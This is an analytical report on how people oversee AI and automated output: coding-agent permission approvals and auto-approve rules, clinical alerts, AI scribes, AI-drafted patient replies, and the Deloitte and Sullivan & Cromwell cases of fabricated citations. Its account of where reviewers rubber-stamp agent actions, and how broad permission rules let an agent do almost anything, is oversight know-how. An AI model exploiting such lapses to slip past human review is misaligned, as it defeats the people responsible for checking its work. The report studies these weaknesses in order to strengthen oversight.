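The comparison has another weakness. It covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing than others from the start to let the agent run.

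Interruptions are also an uncertain sign of careful watching. When Anthropic sorted the reasons for them, 32 percent were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17 percent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who approve each action can also object by rejecting a request. If a turn brings three requests and the user rejects 3 percent of requests at random, the user will reject at least one request in about 9 percent of turns, before counting any interruptions. Interruptions could therefore rise from 5 to 9 percent while objections overall fall.

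Claude Code users rejected 3 percent of permission requests, according to figures that Anthropic published in August 2026, but 39 percent of the plans that the agent presented for approval before starting work. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had also written at least one rule that let the agent run a whole class of shell commands without asking, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

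Some of these rules allow more than they appear to. A rule that lets any Python program run, for instance, allows almost everything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. It published these numbers while arguing for its own automated replacement for the requests.

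### Whether oversight moved or shrank

The 39 percent is the best evidence that users moved their attention to plans. Reviewing plans closely makes sense because they are short and come before the work, and a bad one can waste an hour. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is consistent with this. It analyzed about 400,000 sessions and estimated that people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it.

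But the gap between 39 and 3 percent doesn't by itself show that users paid more attention to plans than to commands. A user who examined both with equal care would still reject far more plans if plans were more often wrong. Some rejections may also come from users who have changed their minds about what they want. The experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, is better evidence that people pay little attention to individual commands.

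Developers' accounts support both readings. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those who answered the question, 71 percent agreed that their reviewing had shifted toward higher-level concerns, such as a change's design and purpose, and 14 percent disagreed. But 47 percent said their reviews fell short of the thoroughness they wanted more often than before AI-assisted coding, while 19 percent said less often. More respondents also agreed than disagreed that code authors now discussed design with them less in advance.

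The survey had a response rate of about 9 percent, and people unhappy with code review may have been more willing to respond. Still, the two answers are compatible, because a reviewer can spend more time asking whether a change solves the right problem and less time checking whether each line works.

Whether that is a good trade depends on where the errors are. At the bank, a plan to "pay the new supplier €40,000 after checking the account number" can be correct while the form that follows contains the wrong account number, and reviewing the plan won't catch that. For programs, automatic tests catch some of these errors, but Newman and colleagues heard about changes that passed their tests and caused damage elsewhere. One AI-written fix solved its problem but broke the way most people viewed their mail, which the team noticed only after the change had gone in.

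The evidence that people look less closely at individual steps is stronger than the evidence that they make up for it elsewhere. Users seem to spend some of the attention they save on plans and design, but none of these sources measured whether this catches as many flaws as checking each step closely.

### Reviewers' own reasons

Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me* before running their coding experiment. Eight were students and four were working professionals, so the interviews are better evidence of how people think about checking AI output than of workplace practice.

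Most interviewees described a calculation in which they checked less when little was at stake, when they were short of time, or when the system had done well before. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another knew that checking so little was bad and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. But people can also make this calculation without noticing. One interviewee said that when very busy they "might not even realize" it, and another noticed only when an AI system cited an article that didn't exist.

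Professional reviewers also give reasons that have more to do with their colleagues. Pressure to review faster had become more frequent for 42 percent of the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed, and less frequent for 13 percent. One interviewee said of people who ask for reviews that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Others had become stricter. One used to go easier on colleagues whose code usually worked, but now checks every change as closely as an intern's, having lost the ability to tell how much of it the colleague had written or read.

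The experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* also shows why activity records are a poor guide to review quality. Participants checked beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, and a log would have counted all of that checking as review. But they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in only 35 tasks, and in five of those they saw the evidence and didn't realize what it meant. Many of the other checks were generic, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own code.

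Performance improved over the session. Participants fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51 percent in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions had done. They checked about equally often in both rounds, but in the second they chose their checks better and understood the results better. Dissanayake and colleagues can't separate the effect of this feedback from that of practice. Reviewers at work seldom get such clear feedback or practice, since a fault they approved may surface months later and be passed to someone else.

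## How clinicians override, edit and accept machine output

Doctors were dismissing computer warnings long before programmers were approving AI-written code, so medicine has older records of how people respond to machine output. Most of these records concern software that always gives the same output for the same input, such as a rule that warns about two drugs or a program that marks spots on an X-ray. Studies of language models in clinics, where they draft notes, answer patients' messages and comment on treatment plans, mostly date from 2023 or later.

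A doctor either accepts or overrides a drug warning, but a draft note can change a little or a lot before the doctor signs it. That makes it harder to tell whether anyone reviewed the note.

### Drug alerts and reminders

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the software compares it with the patient's other drugs and known allergies, and shows an alert if a rule lists the combination as dangerous. Similarly, when a doctor opens the record of a patient with diabetes, the software may show a reminder that a blood test is due. The rules are fixed, so the same record triggers the same message every time.

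Doctors override most drug alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found override rates from 46.2 to 96.2 percent. The share of overrides that expert raters considered appropriate ranged from 29.4 to 100 percent, so a high override rate is weak evidence of carelessness. A doctor may override an interaction alert, for instance, because the patient has taken the two drugs together for years without trouble.

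*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Clinicians overrode 60 percent of the alerts, even though many unimportant warnings had already been screened out. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 68.2 percent of them appropriate. The inappropriate overrides put patients at greater risk of problems such as dangerously low blood pressure.

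Alert fatigue occurs when people get so many irrelevant alerts that they stop giving any of them proper attention. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two possible mechanisms: cognitive overload, in which clinicians get too many messages to pick out the useful ones, and desensitization, in which a message loses its effect because people have seen it before. A hospital would respond to overload by sending fewer messages, and to desensitization by retiring or redesigning the old ones.

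Among 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, the median clinician accepted 19.4 percent of reminders and almost no drug alerts between January 2010 and June 2013. Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. By that estimate, a clinician who accepts 20 percent of reminders at three per visit would accept 14 percent at four and about 10 percent at five. But the estimate comes from comparing different clinicians, and those who get more reminders may also have sicker patients and less time for each message. The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference to acceptance.

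About 26 percent of the reminders and 32 percent of the drug alerts were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already received them for the same patient that year. Acceptance of reminders was 10 percent lower for each 5-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats. Clinicians who had overridden a drug alert once overrode its repeats 99.9 percent of the time.

Overriding a repeated warning may reflect good sense more than fatigue. A doctor who decided in March that a patient could safely take two drugs together has little reason to reconsider when the same rule produces the same warning in June. Dismissing the second warning without reconsidering would be riskier with a language model, because that warning might look much like the first but contain something new.

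Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitization when they followed six newly introduced reminders for at least six months each. Only one, a flu-shot reminder, showed an early peak followed by a fall. The fall probably occurred because more patients had already had the shot elsewhere as the season went on.

Embi and Leonard's *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012) did find a decline in how often physicians responded to alerts asking them to consider patients for a research trial. According to Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*, 178 physicians responded to about 50 percent of the alerts at first and to between 30 and 40 percent after 36 weeks. There were only 907 alerts, or about five per physician, which can hardly have overwhelmed anyone. The physicians may have lost interest in the trial.

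Researchers also rarely define alert fatigue in a way they can measure. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a measurable definition, which used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue. The paper recommends looking for a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline. As with a catch rate, somebody has to judge which responses were appropriate. Only three of the 22 reviews reported how often overrides were inappropriate.

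Removing non-critical alerts seems safe. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55 percent of the physicians surveyed said they dismissed alerts without reading them. Cutting about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month did not significantly change what physicians prescribed, so those alerts evidently had little effect. The result doesn't show whether physicians read the remaining alerts more carefully.

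The timing of alerts matters as well as their number. Hospital doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else.

### Software that reads mammograms

Radiologists have had software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms since the late 1990s. They usually read the images first, then looked at the marks and decided whether to change their assessment. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) covered 43 US facilities, seven of which adopted the software during the study. At those seven, the share of healthy women radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent and biopsies rose by about a fifth, with no clear increase in the number of cancers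 found.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) covers more than 600,000 mammograms. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 screens both with and without the detection software. Those who read some mammograms with the software and others without it found a smaller share of the cancers when they used it, possibly because they were reassured when the software marked nothing.

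*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested how wrong advice affects radiologists. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20 percent of the time and the most experienced about 46 percent.

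Radiologists can also underuse a tool. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed three radiology departments at one hospital for *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*. The AI tools often disagreed with the radiologists' first judgment and gave no reasons. Although radiologists formally reviewed the output in all three departments, only those who diagnosed lung cancer regularly investigated these disagreements and worked the tool's results into their own judgments. Radiologists in the other two tended to accept or dismiss the results without investigating them.

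The software discussed above is now out of date, and a large Swedish trial, MASAI, has since tested a different reading routine. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. According to Lund University, in the trial's AI group an image-scoring system, not a language model, gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

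*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women, whom the trial randomly assigned to the AI routine or to standard double reading. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't find but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20 percent higher with AI. The data were compatible with a rate from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the AI routine met that limit, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

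Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarizes earlier results from the trial, in which radiologists had 44 percent less reading work with AI and screening found 29 percent more cancers.

The gain in sensitivity should be interpreted with care, though. The published rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other, a difference of about 80, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. So most of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them that early is valuable if they are dangerous, but the sensitivity figure also counts cancers that would never have caused harm.

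The MASAI software still did much better than the earlier software, and the routine may be part of the reason, along with the technology. The older software only marked mammograms that radiologists were already reading, whereas the MASAI software also determined which ones got a second reader. Radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare, so sorting should help the two who read each high-risk mammogram, because cancers are more common in that group. The single reader of each low-risk mammogram faces rarer cancers and depends more on the score being right. The trial compared whole routines, so it can't separate the effect of the sorting from that of the marks, or show how either affected the radiologists' attention.

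### AI-drafted clinical notes

An AI scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient, converts it to text and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a draft note. The clinician is supposed to correct the draft before signing it. There is no single right note to compare it with, and products differ a lot. O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, reviewed 57 studies and report that different scribes agreed on only 35.8 percent of statements about the same visit. (This is a comparison between products, so it doesn't show how much one product varies from run to run.)

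*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 volunteer physicians used an AI scribe to produce 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The physicians checked 356 of the drafts for errors. The scribe had left out something the physician would have included in 18 percent of these drafts, made something up in 11.5 percent, and misused something that was actually said in 9.3 percent, for instance by attributing one person's statement to another.

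Most of the errors were minor, but 19 drafts (5.3 percent) contained at least one that the physician thought could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 would have contained an error that serious.

The scribe's vendor could supply editing data for only 960 notes. Physicians changed 9 percent of the words in the median note and left 143 notes (14.9 percent) unchanged. Taylor and colleagues don't report how many of the 143 contained a serious error, so we can't tell from the pilot what share of serious errors physicians caught. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent across physicians. That range is hard to interpret because correcting a dangerous dose can change far fewer words than rewriting a clumsy paragraph.

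In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026), Guo, Hu and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians and found 713 edited passages. Of these, 40 percent involved tests, procedures or orders, 30 percent symptoms, 27 percent medications and 26 percent diagnoses, with some passages counted more than once. Only about 7 percent involved style. In one medication edit, a clinician changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 mg.

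Clinicians who edit notes therefore do correct the substance. But the sample included only edited notes, so it can't show how many notes clinicians signed unchanged. O'Kane and colleagues report that omissions are more common than invented statements and may be particularly hard to identify, since the reader has to notice that something is missing.

In early 2026, the same Irvine group asked 30 clinicians why they edit AI-drafted notes (*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Seventeen mentioned fixing inaccuracies. AI scribes had recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's and picked up a nurse's interruption about another patient's chemotherapy. Some clinicians also complained that the drafts removed the uncertainty they had expressed. One said, "I say 'possibly this'… and the AI writes it as if it's definitive."

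Even more of them, 25 of the 30, mentioned billing, legal or evidentiary reasons. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as protection in case the diagnosis turned out to be wrong. A neurosurgeon added details of earlier physical therapy because insurers wouldn't approve an operation without them. A count of edits therefore includes changes that don't correct errors, and a clinician who edits a lot may be doing so more to satisfy insurers than to protect patients.

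### AI-drafted replies to patients

Some health systems also use language models to draft replies to patients' messages in online portals. Clinicians can send the draft, edit it, or write their own reply. In the early live pilots covered by *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), clinicians used between 12 and 20 percent of the drafts. In one pilot, they used only 2.6 percent with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which covered 366 studies, similarly found that clinicians in live pilots used few drafts and nearly always needed to edit them.

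Clinicians were less careful in a simulation than these figures suggest. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, gave 20 primary care physicians patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. Depending on the draft, 35 to 45 percent of the physicians sent the flawed reply unedited. Only one of the 20 dealt with all four errors.

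Clinicians in the live pilots could ignore drafts they didn't like, so the ones they used were presumably better than average. They were also writing to real patients, so they had more reason to be careful than clinicians in a simulation. But clinicians can edit drafts often without catching errors. In one live study that Hu and colleagues describe, physicians kept the drafts' pleasantries and changed the substance. A busy physician could just as easily shorten the pleasantries and leave a wrong dose in place, and both replies would appear in the records as edited.

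The drafts also did not clearly save time. Physicians in that study spent longer reading messages and no less time replying, and their replies were longer. A physician who uses drafts to get through the inbox faster may find that careful checking takes up most of the time saved, which gives them a reason to check less.

### Whether editing falls over months of use

Data on this are scarce. O'Kane and colleagues found that few studies measure the burden of editing AI-drafted notes, and the Davis pilot lasted only two months. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking the share of notes that physicians leave unedited to detect changes in vigilance early, but they have no trend to report yet.

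In one messaging pilot, the share of AI drafts that clinicians used rose from 17.5 percent to 35.8 percent at follow-up. The first figure came from 27 physicians, and the follow-up added 17 nurses. Nurses in another pilot were more enthusiastic about the drafts than physicians were, so the rise may be due more to the change in users than to growing trust.

Even a long record of edits would be as ambiguous as a record of approvals. If a doctor changes fewer words in June than in January, the vendor may have improved the model, the doctor may have learned to state findings aloud so that the scribe picks them up, or the doctor may have stopped reading the drafts.

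A hospital could tell these apart by comparing a sample of signed notes with the recordings of the visits. But not all products keep the recordings, and O'Kane and colleagues describe automatic deletion as preferable where appropriate. Deletion protects patients' privacy but destroys the best evidence of whether anyone corrected the draft.

### Warnings from a language model in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. Its tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to comment on a visit while the clinician is still recording it. An early version worked only when the clinician clicked a button. According to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, clinicians used the tool in 47 percent of visits eight months after its introduction.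 Some skipped it when they felt confident about a case, so it couldn't alert them if they were wrong.

In January 2025 Penda introduced a version that runs automatically each time the clinician finishes an important part of the record. It shows green for no concerns, yellow for advice that the clinician may open, and red for a serious problem, which the clinician must acknowledge before going on. The clinician can then change the plan or leave it. Unlike the rule-based drug alerts in New York, these warnings come from GPT-4o, a model now well out of date.

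*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Penda gave the AI decision support tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. For the other half, it ran the tool invisibly to record which warnings they would have received. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and several of its employees were co-authors.

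The main measure of clinicians' response was the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved. In the first month, that share was 35 to 40 percent in both groups, so the warnings were having almost no effect. Penda's managers reviewed the warnings and found them generally good.

Some clinicians filled in the record after the patient had already gone to collect the medicine, so the advice came too late. The tool had also become slow under heavy use. Penda rewrote the software so that it answered in under three seconds on average, and coached clinicians to complete the record during the visit. It appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool. It also sent clinicians their rates of unresolved warnings and their rank among their peers, and many were surprised by how they compared.

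The rate in the group with the tool then dropped to 20 percent, while the other group's stayed at 40 percent. Physicians who rated the records without knowing which group each came from found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In the first month, the differences had been about 6 and 4 percent, small enough to be due to chance.

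Penda changed the software and the management of clinicians at about the same time, so the study can't show how much each contributed. The clinicians with the most unresolved warnings got worse again toward the end of the seven-week main period, which suggests that the effect of one round of coaching may not last.

A target like this can also distort what people do, because a clinician can clear a red warning by improving the record without improving the care. Still, there is some evidence of real learning, since the share of visits that triggered a red warning in the first place fell from 45 to 35 percent among clinicians with the tool. Raters found treatment errors in 68 percent of visits that ended with a red warning about treatment, but also in 34 percent of those that ended green, so a green check mark was not proof of sound treatment.

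*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate randomized trial of whether the tool helped patients. The trial ran in Penda's clinics from April to July 2025, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favored the tool, but not by enough to rule out chance. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans.

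Agweyu and colleagues also had a panel of Kenyan family physicians examine 1,000 cases with red warnings. The panel considered about 92 percent of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The panel considered 71.6 percent of these decisions unjustified.

Clinicians ignored the advice in at most 232 of the 716 unjustified decisions. They followed it partially in at least 289, even if the panel objected to every case in which clinicians ignored the advice or followed it fully. A hospital that counted only overrides would therefore have missed much of what the panel objected to.

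This trial added no incentives to use the tool, whereas in the earlier study Penda coached clinicians and told each one how they compared with peers. The low rate of full adherence fits the idea that clinicians respond better when managers follow up, but the two studies measured the response differently, and neither randomly assigned the follow-up.

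## What a signature certifies and who answers for errors

After a doctor signs a note drafted by an AI scribe, colleagues order tests and dispense drugs based on it without listening to the recording of the visit. They rely on the doctor's signature, which also makes the doctor responsible for explaining any errors in the note.

The bank officer's release of a payment works the same way. The staff who send the money don't call the supplier again, and if it goes to a fraudster, investigators will start with the officer. This assumes that the signature has a definite meaning, which it often doesn't on AI-drafted work.

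### Conclusions that travel without their evidence

Office workers often draw a conclusion from evidence and pass on only the conclusion, which James March and Herbert Simon called "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations* (1958). Suppose the bank's second employee calls the customer about the new supplier and reaches a colleague of the person who sent the email. The colleague thinks the account number sounds right. The employee ticks "confirmed by phone", and the officer, who sees only the tick, doesn't learn that the colleague was unsure.

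March and Simon pointed out that people who receive a conclusion can seldom judge whether it is correct, so they have to trust whoever sent it. This reliance gives the sender a good deal of influence. It is also unavoidable, because there would be no point in delegating work if the recipient had to redo all of it.

A language model adds an earlier round of absorption. If it reads the email and the supplier's file and writes "account number matches", the second employee also starts from a conclusion. The employee then has to rely on confidence in the model, which an update can make out of date. Drafts can also omit doubts that a person expressed, as clinicians found when an AI scribe turned "possibly" into a definite statement. By the time the officer signs, two people may have handled the form without opening the supplier's file.

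In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors increasingly examine an organization's systems of control instead of the work itself, partly because procedures are easier to audit than quality. At a bank, for example, checking 1,000 payment files for a ticked box takes far less work than phoning 1,000 customers. The auditor's signature then certifies that the bank has a procedure, but readers may take it as evidence that the payments were correct.

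Checking procedures is often reasonable, since nobody can redo a year's work and a firm with good procedures probably makes fewer mistakes. But staff may learn to produce the files auditors look for, whether or not they do the work those files describe.

### Three things a signature can mean

The officer's signature could mean that the account number is right or that the staff followed the procedure, including the phone call. It could also mean only that the officer will answer for the payment if something goes wrong. Forms rarely specify which, so a customer may assume the officer is confirming the account number when the officer meant that the staff followed the procedure.

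With conventional software, a signature confirming that staff followed the approved process is also good evidence that the result is correct. If a bank has tested its formula for calculating interest, and staff run the tested version on the right data, the figure is almost certainly right. But staff can run an approved language model with an approved prompt and still get a wrong account number, even if the next run would have produced the right one.

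Suppose the officer approves a payment form, and then a crash makes the system process the same email again, producing a new form with a different account number. If someone checked the first number against the supplier's file, that check still supports the first number, but it doesn't cover the second. The mismatch is also a good reason to look again, since at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

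The claim about procedure may be equally true of both forms, so it doesn't show which one to trust. The officer's promise to answer for the payment most easily remains valid, because it never depended on the account number, but for the same reason it gives the next person no evidence that the payment is safe. The promise also takes the least work of the three to give, so a bank with too many forms and too few reviewers will be tempted to settle for it.

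The sign-off should therefore apply to one fixed copy of the output, and lapse if anyone edits or regenerates it. The signer also needs a record, because the bank can't count on recreating the output later. The record should contain:

- the prompt, along with any documents the system looked up
- the model's version and settings, and an agent's log of its actions
- the original draft and the exact version that the signer approved, so that the edits are visible
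- what the signer compared the output with, and when

Most logging software can capture the first three items automatically, but a person has to enter the last. Without that entry, an investigator can reconstruct what the system did but not what the reviewer did. The entry can still be false, because an employee can write "checked against supplier file" without opening the file.

### Deloitte's assurance report

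In December 2024, an Australian government department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the IT system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalizes jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The department wanted a kind of sign-off, in the form of independent assurance that the system was working as intended. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

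Deloitte's final report was dated July 4, 2025, and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published it that month. On August 22, a journalist asked the department about the references. The department later released the journalist's questions under freedom of information law. The report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, citing one of them on five pages, and Crawford had confirmed that neither existed. It also gave a real article by Terry Carney the wrong title and cited it to justify advice about software design, but the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. Fortune (2025) adds that the report contained a fabricated quote from a court judgment, and that Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher, had alerted the media.

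The letters don't show who drafted the faulty passages. But on September 2, Deloitte told Australia's Department of Finance that it had used generative AI to summarize a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that the tools had likely contributed to the errors. The employment department had agreed to AI tools only for analyzing computer code, and it complained that Deloitte staff had apologized for the errors without telling it that AI was the cause. Deloitte acknowledged that it had not followed its policy on telling clients about AI use.

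Deloitte missed the errors before delivering the report, and the department missed them before publishing it. A search for each cited book would have exposed the invented ones. The correspondence describes the two AI tasks as "publishing-related", which may be why nobody searched. Formatting a citation is clerical work, but completing one means supplying facts, and somebody should have checked those like any other facts in the report.

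At the department's request, Deloitte refunded the final installment of A$97,587.11, about 22 percent of the original contract value. After a new review under its chief risk officer, Deloitte sent corrected documents on September 26 and reaffirmed its findings and recommendations. It said the methodology sections now recorded the agreed use of AI on the code, but its letter listed no similar addition about the use of AI on citations.

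Deloitte's findings may well be right, because citing a book that doesn't exist doesn't make a conclusion about computer code false. But most readers couldn't inspect the code. The references were among the few parts of the report they could check themselves, so they were a rough guide to how carefully Deloitte had done the rest.

### Invented citations in court

Under the rules of US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a motion certifies, to the best of their knowledge and after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious case for changing it. The lawyer can be wrong without breaking the rules, but must have made that inquiry before signing.

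On April 9, 2026, the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on behalf of the liquidators of companies in the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. The group's lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found errors in the motion. In a letter to the judge on April 18, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) admitted that the errors included AI hallucinations, meaning made-up citations or quotations.

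The firm had thorough formal safeguards. Its lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use generative AI, and the training told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual required them to check every citation independently. A separate policy covered citation review in general.

Whoever prepared the motion did not follow the AI policy, and the citation reviewers then missed the errors. Andrew Dietderich, the partner who signed the letter, took responsibility for the failure without naming the drafters or reviewers. It is unclear which AI tool the drafters used, according to The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. The opposing firm caught the errors. Its lawyers had not helped write the motion and had good reason to look for mistakes.

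The list of corrections attached to the letter suggests that the review was weak in general. It corrects 21 paragraphs of the motion, and Dietderich thought some of those errors were at least partly manual. It also has 21 entries for other documents in the case, mostly small mistakes such as wrong paragraph numbers, which the firm did not believe came from AI. A review that missed so many ordinary mistakes was unlikely to catch well-written false citations.

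Some citation errors are much easier to catch than others. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* distinguishes five kinds. A database lookup can find a case that doesn't exist or a citation that leads to a different case. Finding a wrong page number, an altered quotation or a real case that doesn't support the argument requires the text of the opinion. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a court rule under which filers must verify that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer could arguably satisfy that wording while citing a real case for something it doesn't support.

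Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about hallucinated material. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). But new cases appear to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 a little over halfway through the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, and thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

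The fall may be smaller than it looks. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, about a third more than the database held at the end of December. Charlotin evidently found many of the older cases after December, and will presumably find more from recent months too.

The database also covers mainly cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the number of fake citations in court filings is necessarily larger. If a growing share of the remaining errors are misused real cases, which take longer to detect, the database's count could fall faster than the actual number of errors.

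### Who takes the blame

A lawyer who signs without looking up the cases is solely to blame for the errors. In other accidents, the person blamed had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to a car's crumple zone, the part that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

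One example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the backup pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

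Elish's more recent example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software misidentified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off because Uber's system was driving. The safety driver was looking down. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

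Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians' only sign of the malfunction was patients' reports of pain. An operator is more likely to become a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little control over, when people want an immediate explanation and the operator was visibly involved.

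The second employee at the bank could easily end up in one. Suppose the vendor updates the model, the error rate doubles, and managers have just raised the quota from 60 forms a day to 300. When a bad payment goes out, the log will record that the employee clicked "approve" but may not record the quota.

But personal liability also gives people a reason to check. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that people in a laboratory task showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The paid testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment had nothing of their own at stake. If nobody is held responsible for an approval, careful reviewers get no credit for the time they spend.

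The courts' experience offers only modest support for this argument. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers $5,000 over cases that ChatGPT had invented. The story was widely reported, yet by early 2026 courts were dealing with hundreds of such filings a quarter. There might have been more without the threat of penalties. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that some of the filers were representing themselves, and these people have no professional license to lose.

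Liability makes most sense where the person can prevent the error with reasonable effort. A lawyer can look up a case in a minute or two, so the term "moral crumple zone" doesn't fit the lawyers who filed the Sullivan & Cromwell motion. It also doesn't fit Deloitte, which chose the tools and controlled the checking. It does fit an employee who has 90 seconds per form and no authority to refuse the quota. Punishing that employee might make colleagues more anxious, but it wouldn't give them more time or put pressure on the manager or the vendor.

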